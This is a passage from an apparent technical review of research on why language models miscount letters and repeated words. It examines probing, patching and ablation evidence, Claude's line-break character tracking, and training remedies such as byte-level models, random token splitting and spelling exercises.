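$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}{\Delta_{\text{first}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}$$

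A value of 1 means the patch completely restored the preference for the first prompt's answer, and a negative value means it weakened that preference further. Most attention heads, the separate units within an attention step, restored less than 5% of the preference. The information seemed to travel through many heads, none of which specialized in letters.

One head in Qwen 2.5 3B had an effect of around −10% to −15%, which Datta and colleagues take as support for suppression in the final layer. But they place that head in layer 32, and the model has 36 layers. They also kept only pairs where the model favoured the correct answer to the first prompt. The patching results therefore show how information flows when the model succeeds, and provide little evidence about why it fails.

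Datta and colleagues did not remove the suspected parts of the model to test whether it would then count correctly. Their results are good evidence that late layers favour a default answer, but not that these layers override a count the model would otherwise have given.

### Ten apples

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* uses a task that doesn't require knowing the letters inside a token. Venkatesh asked five chat models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times, where each "apple" is a single token.

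| Model | Answer with spaces between words | Answer with commas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10 | 10 |

Each cell is in effect a single observation. Venkatesh ran every prompt ten times, but the models always output their most likely token, so all ten runs had to give the same answer.

The wrong answers depended on the form of the question. Llama 3.2 3B gave the right answer when line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, and for two of four other phrasings of the instruction. Llama 3.2 1B answered "8" whether the repeated word was "apple", "cat" or "the", but correctly counted ten 1s and ten 0s.

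Separators also helped GPT-4o mini in Zhang and colleagues' letter-counting experiment. Some of that improvement may have come from the list format, since separators helped Llama 3.2 3B even though each item was already a token.

Venkatesh used the logit lens to trace the wrong answers to single MLPs late in the network. In Llama 3.2 3B, the layer 26 MLP changed the top-ranked number from "10" to "14". In Llama 3.2 1B, the layer 14 MLP changed it from "12" to "8". Venkatesh argues that these MLPs overwrite a correct count that the model had already computed.

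The lens results only partly support this claim. In the 1B model, the top number before the change was "12" for every list length tested from 8 to 15. In the 3B model, it was "10" for lists of 10, 11 and 12. The MLP therefore replaced a correct number only when the list had that length.

### The count, or the length of the prompt?

Venkatesh's main evidence that the models had the right count is a probe that predicted the number of apples from the last position of 13 prompts with 3 to 15 apples. In Llama 3.2 1B, its $R^2$ was above 0.99 at every layer after the embeddings, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

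But each extra apple also makes the prompt exactly one token longer. If $T$ is the length of the prompt, $n$ the number of apples and $T_0$ the length of everything else, then

$$T = T_0 + n$$

A probe that detected only the length of the prompt would predict the count perfectly. The much worse result at the embedding layer, an $R^2$ of −0.17, can't show whether the probe detected the count or only the length. All 13 prompts end with the same token, so the probe received identical vectors there. For each prompt it was tested on, it could do no better than predict the average count of the other 12, which gives $1 - (13/12)^2 = -0.17$.

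The models' answers also suggest that they may not have been counting apples. When Venkatesh replaced the fifth apple with "banana", all five models got the number of apples wrong. Qwen 2.5 3B, which had counted ten apples correctly, again answered "10", the number of words in the list. It changed its answer for only three of the ten possible banana positions. A model that represents the length of a list can often appear to count a particular word in it.

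Ait Hou and colleagues trained probes on 520 lists of common words. On the lists that a model got wrong, the probe's output still matched the true length 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Probes trained on shuffled labels were correct about 7% of the time. For Qwen 2.5 32B on lists of eleven words, the probe's accuracy was 85% and the model's was 5%. However, common words are mostly single tokens, so here too the prompt gets longer as the count increases.

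One control that Ait Hou and colleagues used can't show whether Qwen was counting items or words, because Qwen prefers even answers on this task and that preference would explain all the results. They included a two-word name such as "new york" as one item, so a list of $N$ items contained $N + 1$ words. When $N$ was even, Qwen usually answered $N$, which they take as evidence that it counts items. But when $N$ was 11, it answered "12", which is both even and the number of words, for 85% of the lists.

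In a more informative test, Ait Hou and colleagues put about 760 tokens of filler before the question, and Qwen's accuracy on five-item lists fell only from 100% to 90%. Its answers evidently didn't depend on the prompt's total length, though they may have depended on the length of the list.

Garcia's *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* uses prompts that contain a passage and a question such as "How many cats are in the passage?" Garcia varied the number of cats, the length of the passage, the number of other animals and the spacing between mentions independently, so a probe couldn't infer the count from the length. In Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model, a probe trained on the last position's activations after only a few layers still predicted counts from 1 to 9 with an $R^2$ of 0.993. Rounded to whole numbers, its predictions were right 96% of the time. But the model itself chose the right digit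 for only 13.7% of such prompts, compared with 11% for random guessing among nine digits.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can encode a count of words and still answer wrongly. It leaves open whether the model ever uses the encoded count. In Dai and Fan's experiments, changing what a probe read at the last position almost never changed the model's answer.

### Removing the suspected cause

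If a layer overrides a correct count, removing that layer's contribution should restore the correct count. If the removal produces a different wrong answer, this shows only that the layer affects the output. The removal shouldn't make other correct answers wrong, and the method shouldn't supply the correct count itself.

Venkatesh removed the two suspected MLPs either by setting the MLP's output to zero or, for the 3B model only, by replacing it with the MLP's average output on lists of ten different words. The table shows the models' answers after each removal.

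| Number of apples | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, unchanged | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MLP set to zero | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MLP set to zero | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MLP set to average | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Without the suspected MLP, the 1B model got every answer wrong, including the one it had previously got right. Venkatesh acknowledges that removing the MLP only redirects the failure.

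The 3B model's results are better. Unchanged, it answers "14" for lists of 10, 11 and 12. When the MLP's output is replaced with the average output, the model is right for 8, 9 and 11 and off by one for the other lengths. The replacement is the same for every list, so it can't explain why the answers rise with the number of apples. The rest of the network must have carried at least a rough count that the MLP was masking.

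This result is less conclusive for two reasons. Setting the output to zero should also have removed the interference, but the model still answered "14" for three of the six lists. The average also came from a kind of list for which the 3B model answers "11", so the replacement may itself have made "11" more likely. That could be why the model gave this answer for both 10 and 11 apples.

Ait Hou and colleagues ran a larger test on lists of 11, 13 and 15 words, where Qwen and Gemma models often answer with a nearby even number. They multiplied the output of a late MLP by −0.5, which reverses its effect and halves its strength. In an early trial with only eight errors from Qwen 2.5 32B, the best layer corrected six. But they had tried many layers and kept the best, so a good result was likely to appear by chance.

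They therefore chose the layer using half of the errors and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits. The change corrected 20% of the errors in Qwen 2.5 32B, 25% in Qwen 2.5 14B and 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. In a wider count for Qwen, it corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong. Because removing the MLP's effect did more harm than good, the MLP can't be the main reason for the errors, although it may contribute to some of them.

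Qwen and Gemma both mistake odd lengths for even ones, and in both the logit lens shows the correct final digit ahead in the middle of the network and the wrong one ahead only near the end. Even so, the late MLPs responsible for the error in Qwen do not appear to be responsible in Gemma. Ait Hou and colleagues also tried to predict which models the change would help, based on how concentrated their wrong answers were. They predicted almost no effect for Mistral Small 24B, but the change corrected 28% of its errors.

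Ait Hou and colleagues also tried adding the difference between two average vectors, one from lists of the correct length and one from lists of the length that the model had wrongly given. At best, this corrected 28% to 43% of the errors, depending on the model. The method requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it tests whether one can push the model towards that answer, not whether the model already had it. When they applied it to lists that Gemma had counted correctly, Gemma's accuracy fell from 100% to 35%.

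### Retraining the output

Garcia argues that the model miscounts because the rows of the output matrix that score the digits don't pick up the count, not because something overrides it. To test this, Garcia retrained only the rows for the digits 1 to 9 in Qwen3 8B (36,864 of roughly 8 billion parameters), using prompts with known answers. In the second and third columns of the table, the model's answer was limited to the nine digits. In the last column, it could be any token, and Garcia also trained the rows to score the correct digit above the other tokens.

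| Task | Original | Retrained, digits only | Retrained, any token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count items in a passage | 13.7% | 60.7% | 60.3% |
| Count characters | 49.3% | 98.0% | 57.7% |
| Count items in a list | 57.7% | 99.2% | 92.7% |

Retraining nine rows of Qwen3 8B's output matrix raised its character-counting accuracy from 49.3% to 98.0%. This result bears most directly on tokenization, because the model reads ordinary tokens and nothing before the output matrix changed. The retraining could not have helped this much unless information about the characters was already reaching the last position of the last layer.

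But this experiment is less of an intervention than it appears. The score for digit $k$ is $w_k \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final vector and $w_k$ is one of the nine rows, so adjusting the rows on labelled examples while $h$ stays the same is equivalent to training a linear probe with nine classes. The retrained rows' success shows that the count was decodable from the final vector. It doesn't show that the original rows were the only thing wrong, since good probe results would look the same whatever had caused the model's errors.

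*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* reports that the count's direction is nearly perpendicular to the digit rows. This is weak evidence for a fault, because nearly all random pairs of directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are close to perpendicular. A model that counts well also wouldn't need the two to line up. As the count rises from 1 to 9, the score for "3" should rise and then fall, and movement along a single direction can't produce that pattern by itself.

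Much of the model's trouble was with the format of its answer. When it could choose any token, its accuracy on the passages was 0%, because tokens such as spaces and line breaks tended to outscore the digits. These failures don't necessarily mean that the model miscounted. Tripling the length of the digit rows, without any training, raised accuracy to 26.5%. In free generation, the unchanged model's accuracy ranged from 0.1% to 38.8%, depending on how Garcia presented the prompt and how many tokens the model could write.

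Garcia acknowledges that the digit-only version of the retrained rows got none of the passages right in free generation. Training small additions to the model's attention weights, about 7.7 million parameters, worked much better there, reaching 83% on a mixture of counting and addition. Garcia describes this as correcting the path from the count to the output. But the training used counting problems with known answers, so it may have taught the model a new way to count.

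### A tokenized model that keeps track of characters

Failures are difficult to study because it is unclear what the model was doing instead of counting. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) chose to study a character-level task that a model does well. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they could examine the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed commercial model from 2024.

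The task is to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and source code. If the current line has $c$ characters, the next word adds $w$ characters including the space before it, and the maximum is $k$, the line should break when

$$c + w > k$$

In one example, lines can have at most 50 characters, and the last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51, so Claude predicts a line break. When the element is tin, the line would reach only 46 characters, and Claude predicts the word instead. The input doesn't include the length of any token or the width of the lines. When Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Claude usually placed the breaks correctly from the third line on.

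The calculation begins with the embeddings, which encode each token's length. Acharya and colleagues' linear probes couldn't detect word length at a word's own tokens in open models, so this may depend on the model or the method. In Claude's first layer, several attention heads estimate how many tokens have passed since the last line break. They multiply this number by the average token length, about four characters, and correct the result if the recent tokens were unusually long or short. The second layer refines the estimate. Yehudai and colleagues describe a similar method, in which a transformer can count by averaging over a sequence and then scaling up.

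The estimate is approximate, and probes that read the character count after these layers were typically off by 5 characters on lines of up to 150 characters. Other heads then compare the count with the width of earlier lines. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line, and together they indicate the number of characters left more precisely than any one head could.

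Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether Claude uses the count. They found that the representation of the count lies almost entirely within 6 dimensions of the residual stream. Removing these dimensions in an early layer made Claude's predictions much worse where a line break came next, and had little effect elsewhere. In the aluminum example, they replaced the part of the vector that represents 42 characters with the average for other counts, and the probability of a line break changed accordingly. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because changing the count changed the behaviour that should depend on it.

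The researchers also misled the model by inserting the characters "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. Some of the counting heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and Claude no longer predicted a break. In files that record changes to code, "@@" marks a new section, where it makes sense to restart the count. Most of the other 180 pairs of characters they tried had a moderate effect.

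Their first attempt, using probes and patching, made little progress. They had trained probes for quantities that Claude doesn't represent separately, such as a mixture of the position in the line and the line width. They also found that the count lies along a curve, even though a linear probe could predict it with an $R^2$ of 0.985. In list counting, a probe that Ait Hou and colleagues trained on lists of up to ten items predicted about ten for every longer list. Curvature may help to explain this, because a straight line fitted to one part of a curve can easily fail on the rest.

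Claude's success at placing line breaks shows that a model that reads tokens can keep track of characters. But line breaks depend only on how many characters each token has. Counting the r's in a word requires knowing which characters each token contains, and an error of 5 would make the count useless.

Practice probably explains part of the difference between the two tasks. Every document with fixed-width lines gives a model many chances to learn from its mistakes, and Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny models can learn to place line breaks. But ordinary text rarely requires a model to know how many r's a word contains.

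Claude also seems to use its sense of length when someone asks directly about the length of a text. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose the shorter of two pieces of text, and inserting "@@" changed its choice.

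## Training models on letters or teaching them spelling

Some researchers have trained models to read bytes, because changing the input of a trained model can't show what it would have learned from different training. Others have kept the usual tokens and given models more information about spelling or more practice with it.

### Letter skills that appear late

In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial text to find out when they learn which letters their tokens contain. Each model's vocabulary consisted of single characters and 256 to 32,768 invented words, each a random string of 4, 6 or 8 letters encoded as a single token. The 19 training tasks used sentences of 16 random words. Seven tasks, such as swapping words, treat words as whole units. Most of the other twelve, such as removing a letter or writing each word backwards, depend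 on the letters. None of the tasks involves counting, so the results concern access to letters rather than the ability to count them.

The models could learn spellings only indirectly. A reversed word is not in the vocabulary, so the correct answer consists of single letters. Training on many such answers gradually links each token to its letters. Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time, then rose abruptly. The rise came later with larger vocabularies or longer words.

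The table shows how many training steps models needed before they began to succeed at the letter tasks on four-letter words. The last column covers models in which a small additional network encodes the letters of each token. The main network can attend to these letters but still reads and writes tokens.

| Words in vocabulary | Parameters | Standard model | With letters added |
|---|---|---|---|
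| 8,192 | 10 million | Over 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 8,192 | 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 8,192 | 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 10 million | Over 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 16,384 | 45 million | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 | 150 million | 110,000 | 45,000 |

Giving a model access to letters had about the same effect as making it 15 times larger. The larger standard models still learned the letters, so tokenization delayed this learning but did not prevent it. Cosma and colleagues write that adding letters makes the timing of this learning independent of vocabulary size. This is only roughly true, since two of the three models with letters took longer with the larger vocabulary.

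The scoring probably makes the learning look more sudden than it was. An answer counts only if the whole sentence is right, and Cosma and colleagues record the step at which accuracy passes 0.5%. If errors are independent, a model that reverses 70% of words correctly gets all 16 words right only 0.3% of the time ($0.7^{16}$), while one that reverses 95% correctly succeeds 44% of the time. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge this problem but cite earlier work in which the turning points also appeared with more gradual measures.

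### Why ordinary text teaches little spelling

Cosma and colleagues attribute the delay to people rarely mentioning the letters in a word, because readers can see them. Suppose a language has only two sentences, "The cat purred" and "The dog barked". A model that reads "cat" as token 1 and "dog" as token 2 can learn that token 1 appears with "purred", but nothing in its input connects token 1 with the letters c, a and t. If the two words swapped spellings and kept their token numbers, the model would receive the same input.

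*The Strawberry Problem* puts this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. For a word's context $X$ and its spelling $C$, it is

$$I(X;C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}\right]$$

Cosma and colleagues argue that this quantity is close to zero in ordinary text, but the formula doesn't quite fit their argument. In the example, the verb determines the word and therefore its spelling, so the mutual information is $\log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5} = 1$ bit, the maximum for two words. The text lacks evidence about which spelling belongs to which token number.

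Real text contains some evidence of that kind, such as the clues that Sato and Sasano traced to merge rules and English spelling patterns. Random words remove most of these clues, but the 19 tasks provide far more spelling practice than ordinary text does. The timings in the table therefore can't be applied to commercial models.

To explain the timing, Cosma and colleagues use a theory based on percolation, the study of how scattered links join into one connected network. Picture each token as a dot on the left and each letter as a dot on the right. When the model learns that a token contains a letter, a line connects the two. Early in training, the lines form small separate clusters. After enough lines have appeared, most dots quickly become part of one large cluster, and according to the theory this is when the model begins to generalize. For $|V|$ words of $K$ letters each, the number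 of steps needed should grow in proportion to

$$\sqrt{|V|\,K}$$

Doubling the vocabulary should then multiply the number of steps by about 1.41. In the table, the standard model with 45 million parameters took 1.44 times as long with the larger vocabulary, and the one with 150 million took 1.36 times as long. The theory fits these results better than the assumption that each word has to appear a fixed number of times, which would give a factor of 2. But other theories could predict a similar growth rate, so the match doesn't show that a connected cluster causes the change.

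Cosma and colleagues also trained models on Wikipedia sentences with the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2. The standard model never learned the letter tasks, while the model that also had access to letters improved markedly. However, the standard model had only about 10 million parameters, and Llama 3 8B, which is roughly 800 times larger, can spell most of its tokens.

### Converting a model to bytes

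In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B, an open subword model, into one that reads and writes bytes. Bolmo's small encoder groups the bytes into patches, which mostly match the original tokens. Olmo's large network processes the patches, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes. The researchers first trained the new parts to imitate Olmo while keeping the large network fixed. They then trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens of text, less than 1% of what a model of this kind usually needs.

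The main test of spelling was the benchmark from *CUTE* (2024). Its character tasks also come in whole-word versions, which help show whether a model has understood the instructions. Bolmo scored 78.6% and Olmo 56.9%.

Most of that gain came from the training data rather than the switch to bytes. The data included about 75 million tokens of exercises like those in CUTE, such as spelling and reversing words, though with different words from the test. Minixhofer and colleagues therefore also trained the original Olmo on the same data without converting it to bytes.

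| Benchmark | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 7B, trained further | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE, in English | 56.9% | 72.9% | 78.6% |
| EXECUTE, in several languages | 55.1% | 69.2% | 71.6% |

Further training with ordinary tokens raised Olmo's CUTE score by 16.0 points, and using bytes instead of tokens added 5.7. On EXECUTE, the gains were 14.1 and 2.4 points. The exercises were all in English and made up only about 0.04% of the data.

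The two trained models are well matched in that they used the same data, batch size and optimizer, and the large network received the same number of updates in both. However, Bolmo had the additional first stage and about 4.5% more parameters. It also outputs bytes, so it doesn't have to build an unusual string such as "iclude" from subword tokens. This could help even if it identified the letters in its input no better than Olmo did. Minixhofer and colleagues report one model of each kind, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

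Minixhofer and colleagues say that byte-level models didn't acquire character knowledge in their short training schedule unless the training included the letter exercises, but they don't report scores for a converted model trained without them. Reading every letter was evidently not enough to make the model good at character tasks. The researchers suggest that longer training or more varied data might also have worked.

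Byte-level models trained from scratch had more time to learn from letters, but they did no better. BLT 7B scored 52.3% on CUTE and 46.3% on EXECUTE, both below the original Olmo. BLT should have had a large advantage if subword tokens were the main obstacle, but the two models differ in far more than their input. BLT also scored 15.7% on the mathematics tests, compared with Olmo's 55.3%, so it may be a weaker model overall. Minixhofer and colleagues suspect that Olmo trained on much more text. BLT's scores show that bytes don't guarantee good spelling, but measuring how much bytes help would require a comparison with a matched subword model.

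### Splitting tokens at random during training

A model can also learn more about spelling if its training data shows the same word split in different ways. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) applies the ordinary tokenizer, then randomly splits some tokens into two smaller ones from the same vocabulary. "Example" might usually be one token but occasionally appear as "exam" and "ple". By default, a text of 1,000 tokens gets 100 attempted splits, so it grows by at most 10%.

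They trained models with 50 million parameters on web text, some with random splits and some without. Then they gave all the models the same additional training on six kinds of word puzzles, such as finding which of four words is the shortest or has the most n's. This training and the test both used ordinary tokens. Models that had seen random splits quickly became almost perfect, while those that had always seen the same splits never reached high accuracy.

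Random splits also helped models that had already been trained with ordinary tokens. Sims and colleagues trained a model for 30,000 steps with ordinary tokens, then for 2,000 more with random splits, and it learned the puzzles almost perfectly. When the extra 2,000 steps used ordinary tokens instead, it did much worse. They found a similar difference with GPT-2, a model from 2019, where extra training with ordinary tokens had no effect.

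These results are good evidence that models, at least small ones, learn their tokens' spellings incompletely. During the test, both kinds of model received the same tokens and had the same number of layers and positions to process them, so the difference must come from what they had learned in training. Random splits didn't make the models better in general, since scores on standard language benchmarks were about the same.

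However, choosing the word with the most n's is easier than giving an exact count. A model that has learned only which letters each word contains can answer correctly whenever just one of the four words has an n. The largest model that Sims and colleagues trained from scratch had 275 million parameters, so models much larger than that may already have learned what random splits teach.

Sims and colleagues also trained models to add long numbers. A model trained on numbers split into single digits was almost perfect on questions split the same way, but scored close to zero on questions split any other way. A model trained with random splits did well on all four kinds of input they tried. A skill learned with one way of splitting text may therefore not carry over to another, which could also explain why letter tokens often fail to help finished models.

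### Teaching letters and teaching counting

If models miscount because they haven't learned which letters their tokens contain, teaching them those letters should help. Xu, Zhao and colleagues tried this in *Enhancing Character-Level Understanding in LLMs through Token Internal Structure Learning* (2024). They had models list the characters of single tokens with their positions, starting from the end. For "girl", the answer is 4: l, 3: r, 2: i, 1: g. This order means the model has to compute the token's length before it can write the first entry.

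They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a standard set of chat examples, with or without these exercises for the tokens in its vocabulary. The table gives average accuracy over eight test sets in several languages.

| Task | Chat examples only | With token exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Count a character | 34.6% | 38.6% |
| Give the length | 24.5% | 31.6% |
| Count distinct characters | 9.3% | 18.7% |

Practice on nearly every token improved the model's counting of a given character by only 4 points. Either the model could already list most of the letters in its tokens, or it learned to list them without learning to use them in a count. Xu and colleagues don't report how well the model could spell its tokens before or after training. The averages also combine English with languages such as Chinese and Arabic, where the model's spelling may have been worse before training.

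Token exercises also helped a model locate characters. When Qwen 2.5 7B had to find wrong characters in Chinese sentences, the position it gave matched the character it named only 4% of the time. Again, most of the improvement came from training on the task itself, which raised this rate to 79.5%. Adding the token exercises raised it to 84.7%, and with exercises on whole sentences it reached 87.5%.

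Conde and colleagues trained GPT-4o on letter counts, with no spelling exercises. Besides the version trained on r's, they made one trained on a's and one on m's. The table shows the error rates on new words.

| Trained to count | Errors on r | Errors on a | Errors on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

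Conde and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned how many r's each token contains. That may explain part of the improvement on r's, because training and test words can share tokens. But training on m's also removed about two thirds of the errors on r's, so training on either letter reduces errors on the other.

The letter a is different. Only practice with a's noticeably reduced the errors on it, and that practice almost eliminated them. GPT-4o may have lacked information about a's that the training supplied, or it may have misinterpreted the question, since "a" is also a word. Conde and colleagues' results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

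### What a successful fix implies

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated GPT-4o's errors, and its tokenizer stayed the same. Does it follow that tokenization hadn't caused them?

The tokens therefore didn't make counting impossible, but tokenization could still have caused the errors by making it harder for GPT-4o to learn spellings from ordinary text. If fine-tuning then supplied the missing spellings, its success would be weak evidence about what caused the errors. In Sims and colleagues' experiments, small models could solve word puzzles with ordinary tokens after the right training, but whether they succeeded depended on how their earlier training had split words.

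Fine-tuning gives better evidence about the cause of character-level failures when it improves performance on something it didn't teach. GPT-4o counted r's better after practice with m's, which is hard to explain by newly learned facts about r's. This suggests that the model already had information about the letters but lacked a reliable way to count them, or that it tended to give common answers and the practice weakened that tendency. Tokenization could still play a role, because a model trained on individual letters throughout might have learned to count them without special practice.

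Bolmo read letters and still needed the exercises, but it started from a subword model and its training was short. A more direct test would give matched byte and subword models the same counting examples, a few at a time. If both started with similar errors and needed similar numbers of examples to improve, the errors would have little to do with tokens. If the byte model counted well from the start or needed far fewer examples, tokenization would be at least part of the cause.

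Having the subword model spell every test word before and after fine-tuning would help explain its counting errors. If it had already spelled a word correctly but miscounted its r's, and training fixed the count, then a lack of information about the word's letters would be a poor explanation for the original error. Conde and colleagues didn't test spelling, so we don't know how many of GPT-4o's errors were of this kind.

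### Letters or more computation?

Even a matched byte model could count better because it does more computation on a word, rather than because it has access to the letters. Every position in the input passes through all the layers of the network. For a word with $n$ letters and $k$ tokens, a plain byte model with $L$ layers applies a layer $nL$ times, while a subword model of the same depth does so $kL$ times. If "strawberry" is split into three tokens, that is $10L$ against $3L$, and counting might need some of the extra computation.

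Bolmo mostly avoids this problem. Its large network processes about as many patches as Olmo processes tokens, and only the small encoder and decoder run on every byte. So its 5.7-point advantage on CUTE can't come from running the whole network on each letter, though it could come partly from the encoder and decoder.

Rabe and colleagues came closest to adding letters without adding computation. They gave each byte its own vector, added up the vectors for the first 16 bytes of a token, and averaged the result with the token's ordinary embedding:

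$$e(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left(e_{\text{tok}}(t) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{16} R_i\, e_{b_i}\right)$$

Here $b_i$ is the token's $i$-th byte, $R_i$ is a rotation that marks its position, and $\alpha$ keeps the sum at the right size. If we ignore the rotations, the embedding of "berry" includes the vectors for b, e and y once and the vector for r twice, so it reflects how often each letter occurs. The number of positions in the model's input sequence stays the same, and the added computation is negligible. Rabe and colleagues also trained the models with and without these embeddings on the same text in the same order.

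In this comparison, the spellings more than doubled accuracy at counting letters, to 27.4%. Better information about letters can therefore improve counting without additional positions. But the model with spellings was still usually wrong. Rabe and colleagues don't say how they chose the letters to count, and unless they balanced the correct answers, a model that always replied "1" or always "0" might well have scored higher.

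The full set of comparisons requires four models:

| | One position per token | One position per letter |
|---|---|---|
| No letters in the input | Ordinary subword model | Subword model with filler positions |
| Letters in the input | Subword model with spelling embeddings | Plain byte model |

None of the studies discussed here trained a subword model with filler positions. After "berry", for example, such a model would receive four meaningless symbols, so that the word took up five positions. If it counted about as well as the byte model, the byte model's advantage would come from computation. If it counted no better than the ordinary subword model, additional positions alone would not be enough.

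The one flaw of filler symbols is that their number reveals the word's length. Scrambled spellings would avoid this. The model would receive each token as the letters of a different token of the same length. The positions and computation would be the same as in a byte model, but the letters would be wrong. Single letters in the question, such as the r in "How many r's", would not change.

Rabe and colleagues scrambled the spellings in their embeddings, but report only how well the model predicted ordinary text. Its error on held-out text was 2.901, compared with 2.897 for correct spellings and 2.912 for ordinary embeddings. Scrambled spellings kept about three quarters of the improvement over ordinary embeddings, so most of it didn't depend on correct letters. Counting might be different, since embeddings that contain the wrong number of r's are unlikely to help a model count them. Giving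 the counting test to the model with scrambled spellings would show whether correct letters were responsible for the gain in counting.
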